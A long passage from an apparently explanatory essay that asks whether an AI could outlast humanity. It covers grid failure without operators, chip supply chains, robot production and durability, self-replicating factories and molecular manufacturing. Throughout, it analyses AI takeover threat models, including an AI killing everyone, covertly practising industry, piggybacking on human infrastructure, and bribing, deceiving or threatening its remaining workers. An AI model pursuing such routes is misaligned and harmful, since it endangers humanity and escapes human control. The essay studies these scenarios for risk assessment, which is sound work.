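These are reasons to expect the process to take much less than billions of years, but none of them gives a figure of 500 years. If machinery renewed itself every month, 500 years would allow 6,000 generations, compared with about 20 human ones. Whether that is enough depends on how strong selection is and how much variation error correction removes, and nobody has measured either. Hintze ran his weight-copying populations for up to 5,000 generations, and their score on a simple task rose from 50 per cent to only about 60 per cent before stalling. Real machinery might do much better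 or much worse.

One critic of the argument suggested that an AI that cared about people would see the danger and shut itself down. Defenders replied that it would do so only if it valued no other goal more. Even an AI that cared nothing for people would have reason to worry, because the argument applies to its own goals too. If variants that secure their own upkeep replace those that serve the original purpose, an AI built to prove theorems would eventually leave behind machinery that proved theorems only when this helped the machinery spread.

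A machine lineage might therefore outlast humanity without the first machine surviving in any sense it would have cared about. In a note to AI systems that read his paper, Hintze asks them not to make themselves evolve and warns that after enough generations the reader's descendants would "no longer be you".

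## Running power, chips and robots without people

An AI that can restore its own software still needs electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips, all of which people currently provide. Several writers gauge this dependence by imagining that every human dies at the same moment while the machines stay intact. The AI would then need power within days, repairs within months, new chips within years, and mines and factories within decades.

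### The first days

The power supply would probably fail first. In the Straight Dope column *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, Una, who has spent months in power plant control rooms, estimated how long North American plants would run without operators. A plant stops when it runs out of fuel or when something goes wrong that an operator would normally correct.

| Type of plant | Likely running time without people | What tends to stop it |
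|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | A critical alarm needs a response every one to three hours, and bulldozers have to keep supplying coal |
| Natural gas | 1 to 3 days | Pipelines lose pressure |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Something happens that requires an operator's response |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | A component fails |

The grid would fail sooner than most of these plants, because supply has to match demand at every moment. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops. Generators disconnect themselves when it drops too far, which makes the shortage worse. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how this began to happen in Texas during a winter storm in February 2021. The frequency fell from its normal 60 hertz to below 59.4 before operators could cut off enough customers.

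Una expected that, with no operators to do this, scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours and most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24. Coal produced about half of US electricity when Una wrote and produces much less now, so the details are out of date, but grids still need constant balancing. The data centre in the earlier example ran for a month until a cooling pump failed, so its power supply must have kept working. If everyone died, most data centres would have only their backup generators after the first day or so.

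An AI that already ran the control rooms could do much better. Una described how human operators, given enough warning, would cut off many customers, split the grid into separate islands and disable alarms that might shut a plant down unnecessarily. Nuclear plants could then run for perhaps a year or more before they needed refuelling, and hydroelectric plants until an essential part wore out. Coal plants keep about 45 to 60 days' worth of fuel on site, which might last six months at reduced output, although something would have to drive the bulldozers that move the coal. An AI would also need far less electricity than eight billion people, so it might survive the collapse of the grid in a data centre next to a dam.

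### Repairs and new chips

During the COVID-19 pandemic, office workers made up as much as 70 per cent of a power company's workforce and switched to working from home, according to IEEE-USA, an American engineers' organisation. Field crews still had to work on site. The 70 per cent figure is a rough upper limit on how much of the work software could take over without robots. Software may not be able to do all the office work, and *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020) notes that experienced grid operators are hard to replace.

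Some plants can't run with even a moderate shortage of staff. *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015) cites estimates that a refinery would have to shut down if it lost 30 per cent of its workers, and that about 90 per cent of the staff at water treatment plants are needed to keep them running. Automation has presumably advanced since then, but without people these plants would have to run with no staff at all.

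Data centres similarly divide work between software and technicians. At the hardware failure rates IBM reported, 11 to 26 per cent of the machines would fail within six months without repairs. A single cooling fault could stop the rest much sooner.

Over several years, the AI would need new chips. A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, as *The Closing Window* (2026) points out, and only a handful of suppliers make the memory and the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists ten linked stages, from chip design and materials to packaging, server assembly and networking. Several depend on a few companies, and extra capacity at one stage can't make up for a gap at another.

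Over decades, the AI would also have to replace what these factories depend on, including quartz mines, chemical plants, power stations and the factories that make factory equipment.

### Heninger's suicide argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger of extinction from AI, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a sufficiently powerful AI would be at least as deadly as if everyone on earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". In a 2023 essay for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger replied that both sides can lose a conflict. He argued that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would also be killing itself.

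His reasons are that people run the power grid and make its spare parts, that the processors in data centres last only about five to seven years, and that replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Engineers learn much of the knowledge in that supply chain through apprenticeship and experience, and have never fully written it down. Other organisations that tried to copy this knowledge have found it difficult.

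Heninger accepts that a very intelligent AI might work all this out for itself, but says that it couldn't be confident of success until it had tried. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce the risk but not remove it, because most people have good hands and still need years of practice to learn a skilled trade.

The AI could practise making semiconductors or running its own power grid before it attacked, but people would probably notice. This would be much easier to detect than whether a superintelligence is lying about its goals. The AI could also persuade or force skilled people to work for it until it had learned their jobs. Heninger thinks this would be much harder than manipulating a small group of its choosing, because the people it needs are spread across the world.

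Finally, an AI might not care whether it survived. Heninger answers that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power and kill everyone. He admits that it still might, since some humans commit murder-suicide.

His argument offers the least protection against an AI that plans badly. One reader imagined a system that plays the part of an evil AI, takes over enough computers and power supplies to cause a catastrophe, and later finds that it needs maintenance and nobody is left to do it. That AI would be very bad at surviving, but humans would still have suffered the catastrophe.

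Another reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but complained that Heninger had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's point of view. The reader thought someone who tried would quickly find ways to reduce many of the difficulties.

### Rebuilding from one chip and a robot

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagines how an AI could keep running after everyone has died. In his scenario, an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann runs on one chip with a solar panel and remotely controls one or two robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and solar panel, they can start another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair each other when they break.

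Byrnes thinks an AI would have plenty of equipment to salvage. Many homes contain a usable graphics chip, and he estimates that data centres and other sites hold hundreds of millions more. Solar panels last for about 30 years. Crude robots could be enough, since students have built a remotely operated one for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal.

A critic objected that the power would fail within two weeks at most, long before the AI could rebuild anything. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel for this reason. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but he thinks a good electrical engineer could get around this with car batteries and some wiring, so the AI could too. The critic then agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild the supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

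The critic also expected the first very capable AI to need more computing power than Byrnes assumed, which would make the project harder to start. A typical rooftop panel averages about 70 watts over day and night, while a high-end AI chip uses 700 watts or more. Each chip would need about ten panels, as well as batteries, and today's leading models need several chips to run. The world has enough panels, but the AI would have to connect dozens of them before the grid failed, or have had someone do it beforehand.

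Another objection is that each generation of robots the AI builds might be worse than the one before. Suppose that the original robot lasts 200 days and takes 100 days to build a copy, and that each generation lasts only 80 per cent as long as its parent. The fourth generation of copies would last 82 days, so they would break before they could replace themselves. Repairs would help, and quality doesn't have to decline, because engineers have often used crude tools to make more precise ones. But the AI would have to prevent the decline with its first few robots, before they wore out.

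Byrnes expects chips to be the hardest thing to replace. He thinks they could last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust, while Heninger gives a figure of five to seven years. This difference matters less because the AI would start with so many chips. If 100 million chips failed at a constant rate and lasted six years on average, about 670,000 would still work after 30 years. Unused chips in storage might last longer.

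When the AI did have to make new chips, it could draw the circuits with electron beams. The most advanced factories print them with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complex machines in the world. Electron beams can draw even finer patterns, and Byrnes says the equipment is vastly easier to build. But they work so slowly that matching a modern factory's output might take millions of machines, in warehouses covering square kilometres. An AI with no competitors and decades to spare might accept that, though no company would pay for it.

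This is a good reason not to treat today's supply chain as the minimum an AI would need, since people designed it to be cheap rather than simple. However, drawing the pattern is only one step in making a chip. The AI would still need extremely pure silicon and chemicals, and equipment to deposit and etch each layer. *The Closing Window* notes that new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature. An AI might be faster or settle for worse chips.

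If Byrnes is right, an AI might survive killing everyone. It would still be a gamble, because the AI would be relying on dozens of skills it had never tested, such as building a robot from car parts.

### Using human industry first

An AI could avoid the gamble by waiting. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI can "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it has something better. It doesn't have to invent industrial machines because it can take over ours. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed people. They point out that humans started with nothing on the savannah and still built a technological civilisation.

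Heninger would reply that people would notice. But companies have strong reasons to build and test automated industry themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI systems might first design equipment and direct the human workers who build it, and later operate robots that do most of the work. People would see this happening, and many would be pleased because it would make goods cheaper. An AI with hostile plans would not need to practise in secret if it could practise through the work its owners gave it.

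An advanced AI's dependence on people could also fall gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) suggests that machines in space might begin by importing their most precise parts and slowly learn to make them. It estimates that a mostly machine-run industry there is nearly achievable over several decades to a century. During that time, the AI would still rely on people, who could change their minds about supporting it.

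### What counts as self-sufficient

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) turned the thought experiment into something people can try to forecast. In the full post, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, such that if every human died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". The population would have to adapt to shortages and its own pollution, and protect itself from threats such as geomagnetic storms.

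This test depends on what people have built as well as on how clever the AI is. If an AI could run a power plant but nobody had given it the robots to do so, it might not count as self-sufficient. Cotra thinks companies would put AIs to such work soon after the AIs became capable of it. She expects chip and AI companies to automate as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay them by more than about two years.

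Later in 2026, Planned Obsolescence divided the path into three stages. Cotra starts from the fact that removing all human workers from any major part of the economy has always reduced its output by 100 per cent. Tractors make farms far more productive, for example, but without people they would sit in the fields. Her stages are:

- adequacy, when machines can produce at least something in a sector without people;
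- parity, when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would;
- supremacy, when removing the people would increase output.

Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and may reach supremacy about three years later. She expects AI production, including chips and power, to take longer because it requires many physical skills. Self-sufficiency corresponds roughly to adequacy in production. A civilisation of machines might therefore be able to survive without people but be much less productive than it was with them.

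In early 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagreed when they compared forecasts in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion for the magazine Asterisk. He put the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10 per cent. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

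### Hands

Lee doubts that current robots have good enough bodies. They can dance, because that depends mostly on physics that engineers understand well, but they struggle to pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Human hands have many touch sensors and can move very precisely. According to the magazine's interviewer, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack the sensors to collect the data a robot would need to learn such skills.

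Cotra thinks the main problem is more likely to be the robots' software. Her example is self-driving cars, which needed better software more than better wheels. Robots might also use different senses from ours, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes. If she is right, tens of thousands of robots that are now of little use could become useful after a software update.

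Factory trials give some support to both of them, and show that existing robot hands can do some delicate work. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots that separate pieces of fabric for sewing, which is difficult because the cloth is soft and slippery. Their manufacturer, Aitu, reports a 97 per cent success rate with one type of product and fabric. In another trial, a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without error.

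But the same robots do only one narrow job at a time, and a person presumably handles the other 3 per cent of the fabric. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that the robots are "unable to run an entire production flow without human involvement". In *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), industry executives said that the machines still struggle with tasks that require intuition or depart from their programming. This fits Cotra's view that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies, although routine work does little to test the limits of their hands.

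Lee also thinks robots might not need better hands. If robots were very cheap and reliable, people could redesign other machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

### Robot numbers and repairs

Cotra asked Lee whether, once everyone agrees that the robots are good enough, people should extrapolate robot production as they have for solar panels and batteries. Production is now rising steeply. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts for the first half of 2026, and Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) gives another, by the research firm IDC. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, cites a much higher figure from the head of a Chinese industry body.

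| Who counted | Humanoid robots shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 from Chinese companies |
| Industry body cited by Liao | More than 40,000 from China |

The highest count probably uses a broader definition of a humanoid. AgiBot and Unitree, the two largest manufacturers, account for about three-quarters of the market. AgiBot shipped about 8,600 robots in those six months. Unitree had built only about 18,000 two-legged humanoids in total by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Even if Unitree had shipped all of them in the first half of the year, the world total would have been about 35,000.

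Even the lower counts show rapid growth. Counterpoint's figure was almost four times that of a year earlier, and IDC's was more than five times. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台* (2026) reported on 4 December that Counterpoint had counted over 16,000 more robots in the third quarter. Most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and other public places, so it is little evidence of how well the robots could maintain a power station.

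Lee accepts that manufacturers can often predict how fast costs will fall as production grows. He is more concerned about repairs. A human body can work for decades in many conditions and heal many of its own injuries. A robot isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor, however many the factory can produce.

Suppose manufacturers make 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and double their output every year, making about 26 million in 2035. The number still working at the end of 2035 would depend on how long each robot lasts.

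| Working life of each robot | Robots in working order at the end of 2035 |
|---|---|
| More than 10 years | About 51 million |
| 1 year | About 26 million |
| 1 week | About 500,000 |

Robots could therefore match a workforce of tens of millions by around Cotra's ten-year date if they lasted for years rather than a week, and sooner if output kept growing as fast as it did in 2026. Manufacturers publish little about how long their robots last in hard use, and the G2's eight hours without an error is too short a run to show whether they would last for years. In November 2026, The Economist still said that unreliable mechanisms, limited durability and high costs were holding humanoids back, according to a summary in Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026).

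Lee has also seen robots spread slowly even when they worked. He wrote about Starship six years before the discussion, when its small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but that still hasn't happened. He suspects maintenance and low profits held the robots back, since he knows of no technical breakthrough they needed. Once someone has a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

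He told Cotra that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. The rise in 2026 should therefore count somewhat against his forecast. It would count more strongly against it if the robots were replacing workers in mines and power stations.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, know details such as which settings prevent a specific problem on a specific machine. An AI that had read every textbook might still not know these details.

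Cotra gives two answers. AI companies could train systems on this knowledge while the experts are still alive, because automating their work would be profitable. AI systems might also become so good at learning that they could manage without the experts' knowledge. They would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about how profitable automation would be. Lee suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work and that the remaining people are there mainly to fix machines. He thinks replacing them would save some salaries without making the factory run much faster. Cotra replied that the main benefit would be more factories. TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips, and attempts to build factories in the United States have run into a shortage of trained workers.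 Neither had data on how automated the factories are, and Lee said he didn't know enough about the industry to have a strong view.

Heninger's argument becomes weaker if Cotra is right about training, because the tacit knowledge would no longer exist only in the minds of scattered engineers, and an AI could copy it like any other file. However, the same profit motive may be missing further up the supply chain. A company might pay a great deal to record what a TSMC engineer knows but much less to record how someone maintains a pump at a small chemical plant, and the AI would need both kinds of knowledge.

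### The last 1 per cent

Lee expects people to keep doing the awkward parts of physical work even if robots take over most of it. For most jobs, a cheap specialised robot can do 90 per cent of the work if a person carries a box of parts to it. A humanoid that could also carry the box would be more expensive and harder to repair. Companies might therefore automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire people for the rest and spend their money on expanding production.

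This is a serious problem for Cotra's forecast, because companies aim to reduce costs, and running without people has no extra value to them as long as people are available. A factory with one employee may be almost as profitable as a factory with none, but only the factory with none would keep working if everyone died.

Even if each task in making a chip is likely to be automated, some could still need people. Suppose producing a chip involves 500 tasks, from mining to packaging, and each has a 99 per cent chance of being fully automated. If these chances were independent, the chance that all 500 would be automated is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. Lee draws a similar lesson from self-driving cars. Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled about 99 per cent of cases correctly, but predicting how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent was very hard.

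Cotra thinks the chances are not independent. She compares physical work to intellectual work, where programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with specialised software. Coding, conversation and essay writing came later, at about the same time, because one kind of model learned to do them all. If general-purpose robots develop the same way, a robot that could handle 499 of the tasks could probably learn the last one too.

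Lee and Cotra's disagreement depends a lot on whether robots will be general or specialised. Lee regards humanoids as the best early sign that machines can manage without people, because a company can put one wherever a person used to work. If robots improve quickly but few of them are humanoid, he will conclude that people still have an essential role. Cotra would also count specialised machines if they were doing a growing share of the work of producing AI. She also mentions another route, in which a superintelligence designs tiny self-copying machines and needs few ordinary robots.

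### A thousand people or none

Cotra guesses that AI systems currently need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees, but nobody has counted. Cotra would like someone to map everything that goes into producing AI, work out which tasks people still do and track how the number changes. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) makes a start by using public data to chart which organisations depend on one another, but it doesn't count their workers.

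The number of people needed could fall a long way before it reached zero. Lee can imagine an AI running a whole society by giving instructions through earpieces to people wearing cameras, who would need no expertise. He thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. He still thinks it would take far more than a thousand people, because they would have to be in particular places, such as a certain mine in Chile or up a telephone pole to replace a cable.

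If an AI needed tens of millions of people, it would need something like a working society, with farms, hospitals and schools. It would have to win the cooperation of people in many countries, who could stop it by refusing to work. If it needed only a thousand people, it could try to bribe, deceive or threaten them. For this reason, Cotra thinks an AI takeover would be much more plausible if the number of people needed fell to thousands or hundreds. She thinks AI systems might even take over the world and keep control of it while they still depended on people for important physical work.

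An AI that needed a thousand people would still destroy itself by killing every human, as Heninger argues, but it might survive killing everyone except those thousand and the people who supported them. It would meet RAND's condition of operating without human maintainers only when it needed no one. Until then, an epidemic or a successful revolt among its workers could also end the AI.

The workers would also grow old. To keep a thousand people at work for a century, the AI would need a larger community that had children, or it would have to replace the workers with machines. Lee points out that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could make do with robots that broke down every week. That would take 52,000 robots a year, roughly as many humanoids as manufacturers seem likely to ship in 2026. But the last thousand jobs would probably be the ones that robots were worst at.

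## Turning raw matter into new machines

Premise 3 of the successor argument is that a machine could turn raw matter into whatever it needed. To make a new cooling pump from scratch, it would need iron ore and other materials, energy to smelt and shape them, a design, and tools such as furnaces and lathes. These tools would wear out too, so some of them must be able to make more tools. A very intelligent machine could produce the design by thinking, but it would have to get everything else from the physical world.

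### A machine that builds its own copy

People long doubted that a machine could make another machine like itself, even in principle. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) lists several of their objections. One was that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, as an assembly line can make cars but no number of cars can make an assembly line. Another was that a machine would need a complete description of itself to work from. Since that description would be part of the machine, it would have to include a description of itself, and so on forever.

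John von Neumann, whose work on reliability came up earlier, solved this problem in the late 1940s with his universal constructor. The machine has three working parts:

- a builder, which reads a description and makes whatever it describes;
- a copier, which duplicates a description without acting on it;
- a controller, which runs the builder and then the copier.

The three parts together form a machine, D, and a tape stores its description, φ(D). The builder follows this description to make a second D. The copier then duplicates the tape, and the controller puts the duplicate into the second D and switches that machine on.

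The tape describes D but not itself, so the endless regress never starts. The machine has to both follow the tape and copy it. Its offspring would have no instructions and could not reproduce if it only followed the tape, and it would end up with two tapes and one machine if it only copied it. Cells also use their DNA in both ways, reading genes to make proteins and copying the whole molecule before they divide. Von Neumann worked out his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

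John von Neumann pictured a self-reproducing machine floating in a "sea" of spare parts. It would pick up parts one at a time, join together those specified on its instruction tape, and throw back the rest. He later designed a mathematical version on a grid of squares, each of which could be in one of 29 states, and used it to prove that self-reproduction involves no contradiction.

However, assuming a sea of parts makes reproduction easier than it would be under Premise 3, which requires a machine that can start from rock. Von Neumann pointed out that anyone could make the problem trivial by choosing complicated enough parts. For example, reproduction would be very easy for a robot that only had to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot.

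### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team tried to design such a machine for the moon. Their factory would start as a 100-tonne "seed", roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. Robots would melt lunar soil into slabs for a floor, and others would dig up more soil for chemical plants to separate into elements. Further machines would turn these into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. *Feasibility*, the engineering part of the study, estimates that the seed could make 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year, using about 1.7 megawatts. These figures were rough, and estimates of the total mass of the seed's parts ranged from 63 to 146 tonnes.

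The team's main concern was closure, the share of its own parts and materials that a manufacturing system can produce. They divided it into three questions: whether the factory could make all its parts from local matter, generate enough energy, and control all the work. An advanced AI would help most with control. The team estimated that a full description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which an ordinary phone can now hold.

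Matter is harder, because each machine that fills a gap in production may create new gaps. Suppose a factory starts with n kinds of part, and making each kind requires machinery that adds r new kinds on average. The total is

n(1 + r + r² + …) = n/(1 − r)

if r is less than 1. With r at 0.9, the factory needs ten times as many kinds of part as it started with. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. The world's industry must be closed, since it makes all its own machines, but the team noted that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" was unknown.

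They also calculated how much lunar soil each design would have to process to obtain every chemical element it needed.

| What the machinery is made of | Elements needed | Soil per kilogram of machinery |
|---|---|---|
| The lunar factory's own materials | 18 | 45 kg |
| The average mix of materials people use, excluding fuel | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The full range used by American industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |

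All three could get more than 90 per cent of their materials from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. The last few per cent would require most of the digging. The team therefore thought it might be cheaper to send "vitamin parts" from Earth, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

They proposed reaching full closure in four stages. In the first, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would have to do the same to show that it could reproduce too. In the second, the robot would also make other products. It would work from metal bars and sheets in the third stage and from ore in the fourth. They expected the last two stages to be much harder than the first two. The Columbia robots that grew by attaching ready-made magnetic bars still depended on supplied parts.

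### When 5 per cent of the parts come from outside

Suppose that 1,000 robots can build another 1,000 in a year, and that every new robot joins the work. After ten years there would be 1,024,000 robots. If the robots have 95 per cent closure, they need an outside supplier for 5 per cent of each new robot. The supplier would have to double its output every year, and in the tenth year, when the robots build 512,000 more, it would have to provide parts equivalent to 25,600 whole robots.

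Now suppose the supplier can't expand and provides parts equivalent to 500 whole robots a year. At 95 per cent closure, that is enough for 10,000 new robots a year. The table shows how many robots there would be if none wore out.

| Closure | Most new robots per year | Robots after 10 years | Robots after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 5,000 | 43,000 | 93,000 |
| 95 per cent | 10,000 | 76,000 | 176,000 |
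| 99 per cent | 50,000 | 264,000 | 764,000 |
| 100 per cent | No limit | 1 million | 1 billion |

Robots also wear out, which makes the limit stricter. If each robot lasts five years, the supplier in the 95 per cent case can never sustain more than 50,000.

If the supplier disappears, even robots with 99 per cent closure will eventually die out. They could delay this by stockpiling the parts they can't make, especially if those parts are small and light, like chips. A population of 1,000 robots that each last five years needs 200 replacements a year, so at 95 per cent closure it uses up stockpiled parts equivalent to ten robots a year. A stockpile equivalent to 500 robots would give them 50 years to learn to make the parts themselves, provided the parts didn't deteriorate in storage.

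### How fast a robot industry could double

Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for what might happen once AI and robots can expand industry by themselves. In the discussion *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide this into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines reproduce themselves, and finally factories build products with atomic precision. They also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

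The most detailed calculations are by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. He uses US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. They show, for example, how much electricity and machinery it takes to make aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. From these, Binder works out how fast the whole system of industries could reproduce itself if machines did all the work. Von Neumann devised the mathematics for this too.

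*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* finds that the economy could double in nine months to 1.2 years if it used 2017 production methods and reinvested all output, depending on how intensively the factories run. The calculation allows for construction delays and poorer ores, and assumes that robot bodies cost $30,000 each.

Companies chose today's production methods when labour was expensive. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* therefore lets each industry use methods better suited to cheap robot labour, including some from 1947. Older factories often needed more workers but less machinery per tonne of output, which would suit an economy that could build its own workers. Industries using robot labour would also no longer need offices or driver's cabs.

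| Case | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2017 methods, all output reinvested | 9 months to 1.2 years |
| 2017 methods, with some output going to people | 1.2 to 2.2 years |
| Existing and older methods, chosen for cheap robot labour | 4 to 8 months |

The first few years would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and much of what it makes doesn't help expand production. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time and another two to double again. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects a faster start. He thinks superintelligent systems could create a robot economy within months by converting car factories to make robots (*Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*).

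Binder's calculations are good evidence that existing industry could multiply quickly without new science. But they assume full automation, which is what Cotra and Lee disagree about. The tables also assume that doubling the number of machines doubles output, and they don't account for whether anyone knows how to run them. One commenter on the first part of the series suspected that advanced chip production would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the capital required, so the economy could afford to expand their production. That addresses the cost, but a small industry can still limit the growth of a large one if spending more on the small one doesn't make it grow faster. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but said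 very little about how likely it was.

Binder has a good reply to the objection that some tasks might be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone who had lost other work could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. But this reply depends on people being there to do the work, so an AI trying to outlast humanity would not survive if it couldn't do the last 5 per cent of tasks itself.

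### Machines built from molecules

A much smaller kind of factory might avoid the long supply chain. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things by guiding chemical reactions to exact positions. In principle, they could make a wide range of products, including more assemblers, from cheap and common elements. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) sets out the physics.

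Such machines would have to reproduce, or at least work in enormous numbers, to make anything useful. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, calculated in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to place 6 × 10²³ atoms, the number in 12 grams of carbon. If the assembler consisted of a billion atoms and could copy itself every second, there would be about 10¹⁸ assemblers after a minute, and together they could do the same job in less than a millisecond.

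Smalley didn't think this would ever happen, for two reasons. To control a reaction, an assembler would have to hold every atom near the reaction site, but its "fingers" would also be made of atoms, and there wouldn't be room for enough fingers. He called this the problem of fat fingers. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to one would often not come off.

Drexler replied in open letters, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between the two men in 2003. He said he had never proposed fingers that held individual atoms. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and the molecules would then react through ordinary chemistry. Enzymes and the ribosomes that build a cell's proteins already assemble molecules precisely without such fingers.

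Smalley then asked what kind of chemistry the assemblers would use. Enzymes and ribosomes work in water, which rules out many materials engineers want, such as steel and silicon. Without something like an enzyme, he argued, pushing two molecules together wouldn't reliably produce the right reaction. Drexler answered that his designs used neither enzymes nor water. They were more like ordinary factories, with tiny conveyors and tools that carried molecules into place.

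Drexler was right that his proposal did not include the fingers. But answering Smalley's question about chemistry takes experiments, and few had been done. In 2003, physicists in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to remove a silicon atom from a surface and put another in its place by mechanical force. This showed that stickiness isn't always a problem, though moving atoms one at a time is far from running a factory. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such manufacturing would be, or which reactions it could use.

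Living cells show that some molecular machines can reproduce. A cyanobacterium contains a builder, a copier and a stored description of itself, and makes another cyanobacterium from light, air, water and dissolved minerals. It makes all of its own parts, though it is far smaller than a grain of sand. The fastest kinds double every couple of hours in good conditions, compared with a year for NASA's proposed factory.

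Living cells prove that self-copying machines can be small and fast, but not that they can make everything an AI would need. In the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, a Forethought essay, one commenter noted that fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days and imagined animal-like robots that grew similarly and then built ordinary factories. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts such comparisons as proof that physical things can double very quickly, but regards them as weak evidence about AI. Cells can't supply a power grid or carry energy over long distances, and nobody has shown that a cell-like system could make a replacement for an AI chip.

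### What intelligence can't hurry

Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI questions whether a shortage of brilliant workers is what holds such technologies back, and notes that almost nobody has worked out how hard they are to build. It suggests choosing one technology and estimating how long a given number of AIs with given abilities would take to build it. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build it in a few years, smarter ones could too.

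Experiments would slow an advanced AI down. Suppose a project takes people ten years, of which they spend eight thinking and two waiting for results. An AI that thought instantly would still need two years, unless it could run more of the experiments in parallel or manage with fewer. It could probably do some of both, since better theories help researchers avoid useless tests. But turning a correct theory into a working machine also takes time. Epoch AI notes that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued correctly in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. A rocket first reached space 41 years later.

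Some tests take a long time however clever the experimenter is. In its analysis of how fast an energy supply could reproduce itself, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* describes solar panels made of plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick. The panels and the iron-air batteries that store their power would need to last only a year. But engineers have run the type of catalyst those batteries need for only a few hundred hours. To be sure that the catalyst would last a year, an AI would have to run it for a year or find a reliable faster test.

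Construction takes time as well. Suppose an industry can produce new machinery at a rate of a times its own size each year, but the machinery takes τ years to start working. Its growth rate λ then satisfies

λ = ae^(−λτ)

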